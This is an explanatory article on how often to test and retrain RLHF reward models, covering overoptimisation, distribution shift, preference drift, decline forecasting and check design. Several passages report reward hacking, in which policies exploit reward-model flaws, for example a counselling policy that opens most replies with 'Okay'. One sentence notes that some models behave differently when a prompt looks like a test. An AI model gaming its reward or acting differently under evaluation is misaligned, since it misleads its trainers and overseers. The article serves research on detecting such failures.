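# How often to refresh a reward model: checks, retraining and misalignment risk

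## What a reward model is and what refreshing it involves

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate that response. AI companies use it in place of human judgement when they train language models, because training requires so many scores. Even in the fairly small experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), each training run took 102,400 scores (200 steps of 512 responses). So people judge tens of thousands of responses, engineers train the reward model to reproduce those judgements, and the reward model scores everything else. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

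A reward model reflects how a particular group of raters judged a particular set of responses at one time. Its scores become less accurate as the language model in training, the users' requests and the raters change. A lab therefore has to decide when to test its reward model, when to buy new judgements and when to train a replacement.

### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. A lab starts with a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on good responses written by people. It then collects comparisons between responses and trains the reward model on them. Finally, it trains the language model, now called the policy, to earn high scores from the reward model.

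A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a rater's judgement of which is better. Labs ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Lambert describes how labs collect them in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF. Raters often mark their choice on a scale, such as five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie, and labs commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. The winning response may still be bad, since both can be wrong. Most labs buy the work from outside vendors. A small contract costs about $500,000 and lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

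To get from wins and losses to a score, labs mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With a two-point lead, the penalty is 0.13 if the rater picks the higher-scoring response and 2.13 if the rater picks the other one. The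 reward model is usually a language model in which engineers have replaced the final layer, which produces words, with one that produces a single number.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged. If one reward model gives an average score of 5 last month and a separately trained one gives 6 this month, the increase is therefore meaningless. A more useful measure is agreement, the share of fresh comparisons on which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the rater preferred. Guessing would yield 50%. No reward model reaches 100%, because raters make mistakes and disagree with each other.

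### Training the policy on the score

In the last stage the policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left at that, the policy can drift a long way from the model it started as and end up producing text that scores well for bad reasons. Labs therefore subtract a penalty, and train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

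$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero when the two are identical. The number $\tau$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

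The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. If the starting model gives two responses equally often and their scores differ by one point, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often as the other when $\tau = 1$, and 55 times as often when $\tau = 0.25$. If that one-point difference is a reward model error, a low penalty makes the policy strongly favor a response that is no better. The penalty slows movement towards good and bad responses alike, so it limits the damage from an inaccurate reward model but doesn't correct the model.

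One variation is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes several responses to a user's prompt and the reward model picks the one to send, so the reward model is part of the product. Another is direct preference optimisation, in which engineers train the policy on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. A lab that does this has no reward model to refresh, but its comparisons still go out of date.

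### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is training that keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. It is usually called reward hacking when the policy gets its high scores by exploiting a specific flaw in the reward model. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data but fails to generalise. In overoptimisation, the policy gets better at hitting a target that is itself wrong.

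Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model built on the judgements of clinical psychologists. The reward score climbed throughout training, but the policy's score on an outside benchmark of mental-health conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the end. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

A reward model can be right on average and still overrate certain responses, and training for high scores selects for those responses. As Liu and colleagues point out, many of them were rare or absent when raters made the original comparisons, so high accuracy on those comparisons doesn't guarantee that the reward model will score these responses correctly.

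### Where labs still use preference reward models

Most labs no longer rely on reward models for mathematics and code. They use verifiable rewards instead, where a program checks whether an answer matches the reference or whether the tests pass. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a checker costs almost nothing to run and returns the same score every time. It reserves learned rewards for open-ended helpfulness.

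Rubrics are written criteria that an AI judge applies. They cover preferences that people can put into words but a program can't check. How much they leave out depends on the field. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared programs and written criteria with models trained directly on human choices, across 42 prediction tasks. Programs and criteria together captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Only a model trained on people's choices picks up the rest, which is the best argument for keeping preference reward models in fields such as writing and counselling.

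Labs differ in what they use as a reward model and where its labels come from. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek gave up conventional reward models even for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself acts as judge, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it scores, but still trained it largely on human comparisons. The last stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an off-the-shelf reward model and no new labels. A lab that does this can check its reward model but has no labelling operation to refresh it with.

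### Four jobs that go by the name of refresh

People in the field use "refresh" loosely. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses it for adding responses from newer models to a chat dataset, which involves no reward model. Where there is a reward model, a lab may mean any of four jobs by the word.

One way to refresh a reward model is to relabel old responses by having raters rejudge pairs that an earlier group compared. This makes sense when the guidelines have changed or the earlier labels look unreliable. But relabeling provides no information about the kinds of responses the policy has only recently begun to produce.

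Refreshing a reward model may involve collecting comparisons on new responses from the current policy or a closely related model. Lambert considers such data particularly important because phrasing differs between model families, and the reward model has to be accurate on the phrasing it is used to score.

Refreshing may involve retraining the reward model, either on the new comparisons alone or on old and new together. Baldo and colleagues used both, adding about 15,000 pairs to an original set of about 30,000.

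Or it may retrain the policy against the new reward model. Users notice nothing until this happens. The product runs on weights that training against the old reward model produced, and a better scorer sitting on the lab's servers does not alter them. (Best-of-N sampling is the exception, since there a new reward model takes effect as soon as engineers switch it in.)

Below, a refresh means collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model on them. It does not include retraining the policy, which is called policy retraining. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) breaks down costs in a similar way, listing serving a reward model, monitoring it, refreshing its data and updating it separately. All of these costs recur. Once the policy has trained against the new reward model, its responses shift again, which is why the textbook *Deep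 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process that is rarely a single pass.

### Decline, check, failure, replacement

Engineers who maintain machinery have long faced the same decision. A pump can wear until it no longer does its job to an acceptable standard, even if it still turns, and the operator then repairs or replaces it. In condition-based maintenance, the operator bases that decision on measurements of the pump's condition, such as its vibration, and not on its age alone.

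Maintenance terms can also be applied to reward models. Decline is the loss of agreement over time. A check, which a maintenance text would call an inspection, is a scheduled test of the reward model against fresh labels. Failure means that agreement has dropped below the standard the lab set, so what counts as failure depends on the lab's choice. A refresh corresponds to a replacement.

Maintenance engineers also distinguish self-announcing failures from hidden ones. A burst tyre is self-announcing because the driver notices within seconds. A standby generator that will no longer start looks the same as a working one, so its owner discovers the failure only by testing it or when the power goes out. Hidden failures need checks, and the harm they do grows with the time between the failure and the next check.

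A reward model scores every response, and nothing in its output shows when a score is worthless. In the counselling experiment, the training curve kept rising while quality fell, and Baldo and colleagues saw the fall only because they were running an outside benchmark. Accuracy on stored comparisons didn't reveal the problem either. Their original reward model scored 78.48% on its test set and the retrained one 78.61%, but training against either produced the same rise and fall.

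People can notice some flaws without a check. Baldo and colleagues also trained a policy to write fiction, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", which anyone who read ten of them would notice. But a casual reader won't notice a drop in agreement from 78% to 74%, which means four more wrong orderings in every hundred comparisons.

### The running example

The arithmetic of checking and refreshing is easier to follow with one set of numbers. The following figures are invented.

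| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Agreement of a new reward model | 78% |
| Agreement at which it counts as failed | 74% |
| Average time to failure | 40 weeks |
| Cost of one comparison | $20 |
| Cost of a check (900 comparisons) | $18,000 |
| Cost of a refresh | $400,000 |
| Cost of each lost point of agreement | $12,500 a week |
| Cost of a failed reward model (four points lost) | $50,000 a week |

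One failure per 40 weeks is a failure rate of 2.5% a week. A refresh costs as much as eight weeks of undetected failure, and a check costs as much as two and a half days of it. A reward model at 76% agreement still counts as working, but its decline is already costing the lab $25,000 a week.

The example's starting agreement is about equal to the test accuracy of the counselling reward model, and the price of a refresh is somewhat below Lambert's figure for a small labelling contract. At $20 each, $400,000 would buy at most 20,000 comparisons. The $12,500 is much less certain. It covers worse responses reaching users and training time spent in the wrong direction, and a real lab would have to estimate it from its own business. The example also assumes that the policy is trained more or less continually, so a failed reward model does harm every week and a new one comes into use at once.

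## Identifying what goes out of date and how fast

The running example assumes an average life of 40 weeks. A lab with a real reward model has to estimate that figure, which requires knowing why agreement is falling. The policy may now produce responses unlike those that raters compared, users may be sending different requests, or people may now want different answers to the same request. These changes happen at different speeds and show up differently in the data.

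### The policy moves away from the training data

Raters usually compare responses from the starting model, since no trained policy exists when the lab collects the labels. Training then changes what the policy writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why the reward model becomes less accurate as this happens. A reward model can only approximate human judgement, and its training finds the approximation with the smallest error on the starting model's responses. A different approximation would fit the current policy's responses better. Similarly, a straight line fitted to the left end of a curve fits the right end poorly, and collecting more points at the left end doesn't help. Even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's responses would generally not give a lab the best reward model for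 its current policy.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a ceiling on the damage. They relate the reward model's error on its training data to its error on the policy's own outputs, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\big|\text{average error on the policy's outputs}\big| \;\le\; C \times \text{root-mean-square error on the training data}$$

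The multiplier $C$ measures how much the policy's outputs differ from the training data. It is based on the ratio of each prompt-response pair's probability under the current policy to its probability in the training data. $C$ is the square root of the average squared ratio over the training data, so it equals 1 when the two distributions match.

Suppose that 1% of the training responses are flattering but worthless, and that the reward model gives them 1 when the correct score is 0. It scores everything else correctly. The root-mean-square error on the training data is then 0.1, and the average score is only 0.01 too high. Now suppose the policy learns to give these flattering responses 20% of the time. Its average score is then 0.2 too high, twenty times the original 0.01, although the reward model hasn't changed. $C$ is about 2.2, so the ceiling on this error is 0.22, slightly above the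 actual 0.2.

The ceiling soon becomes too high to be useful. If the prompts stay the same, $C$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the policy's KL divergence from the model that wrote the training responses. At a KL divergence of 4.6, $C$ is at least 10, so a training error of 0.1 puts the ceiling at 1 or more, the whole scale. If the policy writes responses that had no chance of appearing in the training data, there is no ceiling. Tang and colleagues also didn't measure any reward models, and their training error is a distance from true quality, which no lab can observe directly. Their result explains how the error grows but can't predict when a reward model will fail.

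Experiments that remove the mismatch without new labels are better evidence that it does harm. Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model on its original comparisons during policy training, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. If the policy has become three times as likely to write each response in a pair, that pair counts nine times as much. This produced better policies than standard training on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another method, which keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses. It sped up training and gave better results on a separate test set. Neither method used labels for the new responses, so the gains most likely came from a better fit to what the policy now writes. Reweighting becomes noisy when a few pairs carry most of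 the weight, and it can't help if none of the old pairs resembles the new responses.

### Users bring different requests

Tang and colleagues show that $C$ is at most the product of two factors, one for prompts and one for the policy. Separating them is useful in practice because a lab can do little about what users ask but can slow or stop training its policy.

The best figures on how users' requests change come from Hicke and Tomlinson's *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026). They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024 and had a language model sort them by task. They did the same for WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their data. The table gives each task's share of conversations at the start and end of each study period.

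| Task | Copilot, start | Copilot, end | WildChat, start | WildChat, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| Gathering information | 12.7% | 19.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 22.8% | 55.3% |

Information gathering became more common among Copilot users and less common among WildChat users, so a lab has to classify its own traffic rather than assume it follows another product's trend.

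If a reward model's agreement were six points higher on fact lookups than on everything else, a shift like Copilot's, where the share of lookups fell by 13.2 percentage points, would lower overall agreement by 0.8 points in six months. The gap would have to be 30 points for this shift to use up the four points that the running example allows. The prompt factor in Tang and colleagues' inequality is also small, at about 1.05 for Copilot and 1.27 for WildChat when all other tasks are grouped together. Changes within each category would raise both figures, but they would have to be large for either figure to approach a policy factor of 10.

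Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 Copilot users and found that their habits hardly changed. The mix shifted because new users differed from earlier ones, and the changes in the population were about three times as large as those in individuals. A lab should therefore expect its prompts to change when its product gains users, for instance after a launch in a new country, and sign-up figures may give some warning.

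*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people discussed a wider range of topics with ChatGPT over time, with a marked increase after OpenAI released GPT-4o. A lab may therefore change what its users ask for by releasing a better model. The paper also reports that people asked more questions about health and mental health, for which a general-purpose set of comparisons may be of little use.

Sometimes the decline has a cause other than a change in users. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, found no detectable change over four weeks in how vulnerable the users were (p = 0.58). Yet one type of chatbot response became less common by 6.2 percentage points, or 6.3 points when the researchers held the mix of users at its first-week level. A lab can run the same calculation on agreement by weighting each week's results to match the original mix of tasks. Any fall that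 remains has a cause other than the change in that mix. However, four weeks is short, and users may have disclosed more within each category without changing the totals.

### People change their minds, or seem to

Preferences themselves can change. Much of the direct evidence comes from areas other than chatbots, and the most detailed study concerns kidney transplants. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life each patient would gain, their dependants, their drinking and any violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognise them. The results cover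 the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models from two sessions tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

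This instability made people harder to predict. The researchers compared 153 participants who were unsteady on both measures with 147 who were steady on both. Preference models trained separately for each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. With one model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. For the unsteady group, error also rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance.

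These people may have changed their values, or they may have answered carelessly. A change in values makes the reward model's old comparisons wrong. Careless answers at a constant rate lower agreement from the first day but do not make it fall further, and a lab that retrains in response to them gains nothing from the refresh.

People's choices alone often can't show why their decisions changed. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants based their later decisions on fewer features. The participants may have worked out what they cared about most, which would make their later answers better to learn from, or they may have been tired, which would make the earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

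A lab can partly distinguish changes in preferences from noise by repeating comparisons, as this study did, but over a longer period. Raters could judge some pairs twice in one day and again after six months, with the same-day reversals measuring noise. If reversals are no more common after six months, preferences have probably held steady. A higher rate may mean that preferences have changed, although raters becoming less careful would also raise it.

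The study doesn't provide a rate of decline for a reward model, because it lasted only days, its choices were hypothetical, and deciding who should get a kidney is much harder than deciding which of two emails reads better.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

If preferences do change, a lab can train on all its comparisons but count the old ones for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which the reward depends on time. They then multiply the penalty for each comparison by a weight that shrinks with age:

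$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1}\, \log P(\text{winner}_i \succ \text{loser}_i)$$

Here $T$ is the present time step, $t_i$ is the step at which the rater made comparison $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps and 90% in about 45. The weights add up to at most 20 steps' worth of data. If each step is a week, a lab that collects 500 comparisons a week would in effect train on at most 10,000, no matter how many years of labels it had.

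Son and colleagues tested the weighted method in direct preference optimisation. They simulated changes in preference by labelling earlier data with one reward model and later data with another. When most labels had flipped and the change was recent, models trained the ordinary way mostly learned the old preferences, and the weighted method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. In another test, they gradually shifted the preferred answers to opinion questions from American ones towards German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The weighted method scored above 60% and ordinary training about 55%. When preferences did not change, weighting did not reduce accuracy.

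$\gamma$ is hard to choose. Their theoretical formula requires an upper limit on how much preferences have changed, and in one set of experiments they set $\gamma$ using the date of the change. They knew both because they had created the change themselves. A lab would have to guess them, and a low $\gamma$ discards good labels.

Uniform weighting also treats every preference as equally out of date, but someone who now wants longer answers still wants them to be true. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a method that forgets selectively. A small model predicts how a user will rate each candidate response. When a prediction is surprisingly wrong, the method increases the model's uncertainty about the features involved and leaves the rest alone. On a dataset of 1,500 people rating 21 language models, with simulated changes in taste, this beat uniform forgetting by 3 to 10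 points. The method chooses between finished responses and doesn't train a policy, so the setting is quite different from RLHF. Still, the result suggests that a lab should measure agreement separately for each type of preference before discarding old data.

Both papers simulated the change, so neither shows how fast real preferences about chatbot responses change. A lab that wants to know that rate will have to measure it.

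### Two clocks

A reward model's age needs to be measured in both calendar time and policy training. Users and preferences change by the week, even during a two-month pause in training. The policy changes only when engineers train it, so that change is measured in optimisation steps or KL divergence. *Maintenance Optimization* (Mazzuchi, van Noortwijk and Kallen, 2007) makes the same distinction between maintenance at regular intervals of time and maintenance after a fixed amount of use.

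For a lab that trains heavily, changes in the policy probably make a reward model out of date faster than changes in users, preferences or raters. In the counselling experiment, quality rose and then fell within 200 training steps, while Copilot's mix of tasks took six months to shift noticeably. A lab that trains continually at a steady pace will find it hard to separate the two effects from agreement figures alone, because both grow over the same period. A pause in training helps, since any decline during the pause must come from users, preferences or raters.

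KL divergence is usually a better measure of how far the policy has moved than the number of steps, because a step can be large or small. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. KL divergence also grows at very different rates under different training methods, so a limit set for one method means little for another. For best-of-N sampling it is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is only 5.9 for 1,000 candidates. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

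### The 2022 scaling law and what came after

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far a policy can move before overoptimisation sets in. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Then they optimised against the small models and used the large one to measure true quality. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed

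$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first term is the early improvement, and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors in the reward model reduce it. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N sampling, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to results from up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

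Fitting the reinforcement-learning formula to a few early checkpoints is an unreliable way to predict when to stop, because small errors in the coefficients can move the predicted peak a long way. The peak lies at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.30$, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 106. With $\beta = 0.33$, it peaks at 58. A 10% error in $\beta$ therefore nearly halves the predicted KL divergence, and measurements of true quality are rarely that precise.

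*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that have no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. A formula with $d^2$ in place of $d \log d$ fitted about as well, so the exact form is still uncertain.

Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the lab allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

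$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The reasoning is that a policy can gain only by choosing well among responses, and $M$ comparisons contain limited information about which ones are good. Once the KL divergence $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving the policy further risks overoptimisation without adding any benefit. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore adds only about 0.7 to the KL divergence a lab can safely use. Going from 20,000 comparisons to 40,000 would raise the best achievable gain by about 3%.

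Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. The formula fitted well, and clearly better than formulas in which the gain grows with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest reward models, plain $\log M$ fitted just as well. They sampled and reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Their theory also assumes that the lab chooses its pairs without knowing anything about the responses' quality. Comparisons of the current policy's responses break that assumption, because training against the old reward model has already selected those responses. This is a good reason to expect little from buying more of the same labels, but it does not show how much new labels on new responses would help.

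### Models of decline

To forecast a failure, a lab needs a model of how the loss of agreement builds up. Let $X(t)$ be the number of points of agreement lost by time $t$, measured on whichever clock applies. The reward model fails when $X(t)$ reaches 4.

The movement of the policy suggests a loss that accumulates in irregular steps and doesn't reverse while training against the same reward model continues. Engineers model this kind of wear with a gamma process, which Mazzuchi and colleagues recommend for gradual damage from continuous use. Each period's loss is a random amount, never negative and independent of the other periods, so that

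$$X(t) \sim \text{Gamma}(\text{shape } at,\ \text{scale } b), \qquad \text{mean} = abt, \qquad \text{variance} = ab^2t$$

To fit a gamma process, a lab needs the losses over several intervals of equal length. The variance of those losses divided by their mean gives $b$, and the mean divided by $b$ gives $a$. If the weekly loss averages 0.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.1, then $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, and about 95% of failures fall between weeks 28 and 54. A gamma process doesn't allow losses to reverse, but measured agreement often rises between checks by chance. The lab therefore has to add sampling error to the model, or the fit will fail the first time agreement appears to recover.

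An ordinary gamma process also has no upper limit, and agreement can't fall forever. Chen and Yuan (2025), in *Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration*, deal with the same problem in bridges, whose condition scores stop at zero. They pass a gamma process $G(t)$ with scale 1 through a curve that levels off:

$$X(t) = x_{\lim}\,\big(1 - e^{-(G(t)/s)^{k}}\big)$$

Here $x_{\lim}$ is the largest possible loss, and $k$ and $s$ set the shape and speed of the decline. Chen and Yuan describe $G(t)$ as an "internal aging clock" that runs at an irregular pace. They estimate the parameters from repeated inspections of many bridges, and a lab would similarly need the check histories of several reward models.

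If the floor is 50% agreement, the level expected from guessing, then $x_{\lim}$ is 28 points. With $k = 1$ and an initial loss of 0.1 points a week, the average path reaches failure after 43 weeks instead of 40, a difference too small to justify the extra parameters. But the decline may level off much earlier, for instance if the policy changes its style on only some kinds of prompt. If agreement levels off at 72%, the same initial rate leads to failure after 66 weeks. Agreement could also fall below 50%, because a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward model can produce pairs on which the reward model does worse than guessing.

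User requests can move back as well as forward. Students leave in summer and return in autumn. A Wiener process, or random walk with drift, allows for this:

$$X(t) = \mu t + \sigma B(t)$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average loss per week. $B(t)$ is a random walk whose change over any period is normally distributed, with a variance equal to the length of the period. The time to reach a loss of $L$ has mean $L/\mu$ and variance $L\sigma^2/\mu^3$. With $\mu = 0.1$, the standard deviation of the failure date is 6 weeks if $\sigma = 0.1$, about the same as under the gamma process, and 19 weeks if $\sigma = 0.3$. Gradual changes in preference fit this model too. Fitting it requires agreement figures over a long period. The length of the period matters more than the number of checks because, apart from sampling error, the estimate of $\mu$ is the total loss divided by the total time.

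Some declines are abrupt. A policy may discover an exploitable flaw, a news event may change what people consider acceptable, or the company may rewrite its guidelines. If such events are equally likely in any week, the chance that the reward model still works after $t$ weeks is

$$P(\text{still working}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the failure rate, 2.5% a week in the running example. To estimate it, a lab divides the number of failures by the total weeks in service. Failures are rare, so the estimate is poor for a long time. Three failures in 120 weeks give a rate of 2.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 7.3%, or an average life of anywhere between 14 and 194 weeks.

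Whether reward models fail at a constant rate or wear steadily matters a great deal, even when their average life is the same. At a constant rate of 2.5% a week, 22% of reward models fail in the first ten weeks, while practically none do under the gamma process above. Mazzuchi and colleagues note that preventive replacement only makes sense if the failure rate rises with age. Under a constant rate, a reward model that still works after a year is as good as a new one, so replacing it because of its age wastes the $400,000. Under steady wear, the same model is nearly due for a refresh.

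### Forecasting the failure date from a few checks

At a steady loss of 0.1 points a week, the running example's four points would be gone in 40 weeks. But a lab that has made only three or four checks can't know the rate nearly well enough to set a date this way.

Sampling error makes the rate of decline hard to measure. A check of 900 comparisons measures agreement with a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is as much as the reward model loses in 14 weeks. The next table assumes that the lab fits a straight line to its results and that the line's slope happens to equal the true rate. It gives the range of rates consistent with the data at 95% confidence.

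| Checks made | Weekly loss consistent with the data | Failure date |
|---|---|---|
| Three, at weeks 0, 4 and 8 | −0.38 to 0.58 points | Week 7 to never |
| Four, at weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12 | −0.20 to 0.40 points | Week 10 to never |
| Four, at weeks 0, 13, 26 and 39 | 0.01 to 0.19 points | Week 21 to year 11 |

After four monthly checks, the lab can't tell whether the reward model is getting worse. Spacing the checks quarterly helps a lot, but by the last one the reward model is a week from failure. If the lab kept to four monthly checks, it would need about 34,000 comparisons in each to narrow the forecast to between weeks 27 and 78. At $20 per comparison, one such check would cost more than a refresh.

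Moradi, Drent and colleagues (2026), in *Risk or Replace*, study a similar problem in machinery, where every component wears at its own unknown rate. Their method starts from the spread of rates across the population of components and updates the estimate for each one as its data come in. It replaces a component when the wear comes within a safety margin of failure, and the margin depends on the current estimate of the rate. They prove that the cost approaches what it would be if the true rate were known, provided that components last much longer than the interval between decisions. A lab has less data to work with, because Moradi and colleagues assume sensors that supply plenty, while a lab may get four noisy readings in a reward model's lifetime.

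A lab can still use the loss rates of its earlier reward models as the starting estimate for a new one. Suppose the earlier models lost 0.1 points a week on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between models. Four monthly checks on the new model suggest a loss of 0.3 points a week, which would mean failure at week 13. Weighting the two sources by their precision gives the history about 90% of the weight and the new checks about 10%. The combined estimate is 0.12 points a week, with failure at about week 34. If a lab keeps dated agreement figures, KL divergences and task mixes for every reward model it retires, it will have a usable forecast for the next one before the first check. There is no such history for a lab's first reward model, so any failure date set in the first few months is mostly a guess.

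## Measuring how far the reward model has declined

A check needs fresh human judgements. Most labs have a test set of comparisons kept out of training, but running the reward model on it again can't reveal a decline. The model's weights don't change after training, so it gives the same response the same score. If it agreed with 78% of the stored labels in week 1, it will agree with 78% in week 40, unless someone has changed the software around it. The test set holds old prompts and the starting model's responses, judged under old guidelines. Even a retrained reward model may score about the same on it, as happened in the counselling experiment.

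Unfamiliar responses can reduce a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues describe a reward model that was right on 72.3% of familiar pairs. Its accuracy fell to 70.3% when experimenters translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones. Random words are a crude imitation of how training changes a policy's responses, but the result is a good reason to check the reward model on responses from the current policy.

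### Running a check

The lab draws prompts at random from the past week or two of use and has the current policy write several responses to each, using the settings users get. Raters then compare two responses to the same prompt. Responses from ordinary traffic are better than newly generated ones, since some models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

Comparing responses to the same prompt matters because scores can reflect how easy a prompt is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied a language model that scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring of the four responses captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. The model also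 gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs, so a check should count ties separately.

Training pushes the policy towards responses that already score highly, so the check should include extra pairs from the top of the score range. If a lab ranks its pairs by the higher of their two scores and takes 20% of its comparisons from the top tenth, it can estimate overall agreement by counting each of those comparisons as half and each of the others as 1.125. The extra sampling raises the variance of the overall estimate by only about 6%, but taking 40% from the top tenth would raise it by 38%.

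Raters shouldn't see the reward model's scores, because some would go along with them and inflate the measured agreement. They should also see the two responses in random order and follow the same guidelines as in earlier checks, unless the lab has since changed them.

A second rater should judge some of the pairs so the lab can estimate how often raters make mistakes. If each rater independently picks the wrong response with probability $e$, two raters disagree on a share $2e(1-e)$ of pairs. Disagreement on 18% of pairs implies a label error rate of 10%, but with 100 repeated pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 6% to 15%. Repeat ratings also don't reveal mistakes that raters share, such as preferring a confident answer that is false.

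Raters may want different things even when they make no mistakes. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, note that some raters favor strict refusals and others a helpful redirection. They trained ten language models on a public set of human comparisons. None reached 0.74 from the text alone, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. When the researchers added measures such as response length and toxicity, the best model reached 0.84. A lab should therefore judge later results against the new reward model's starting score.

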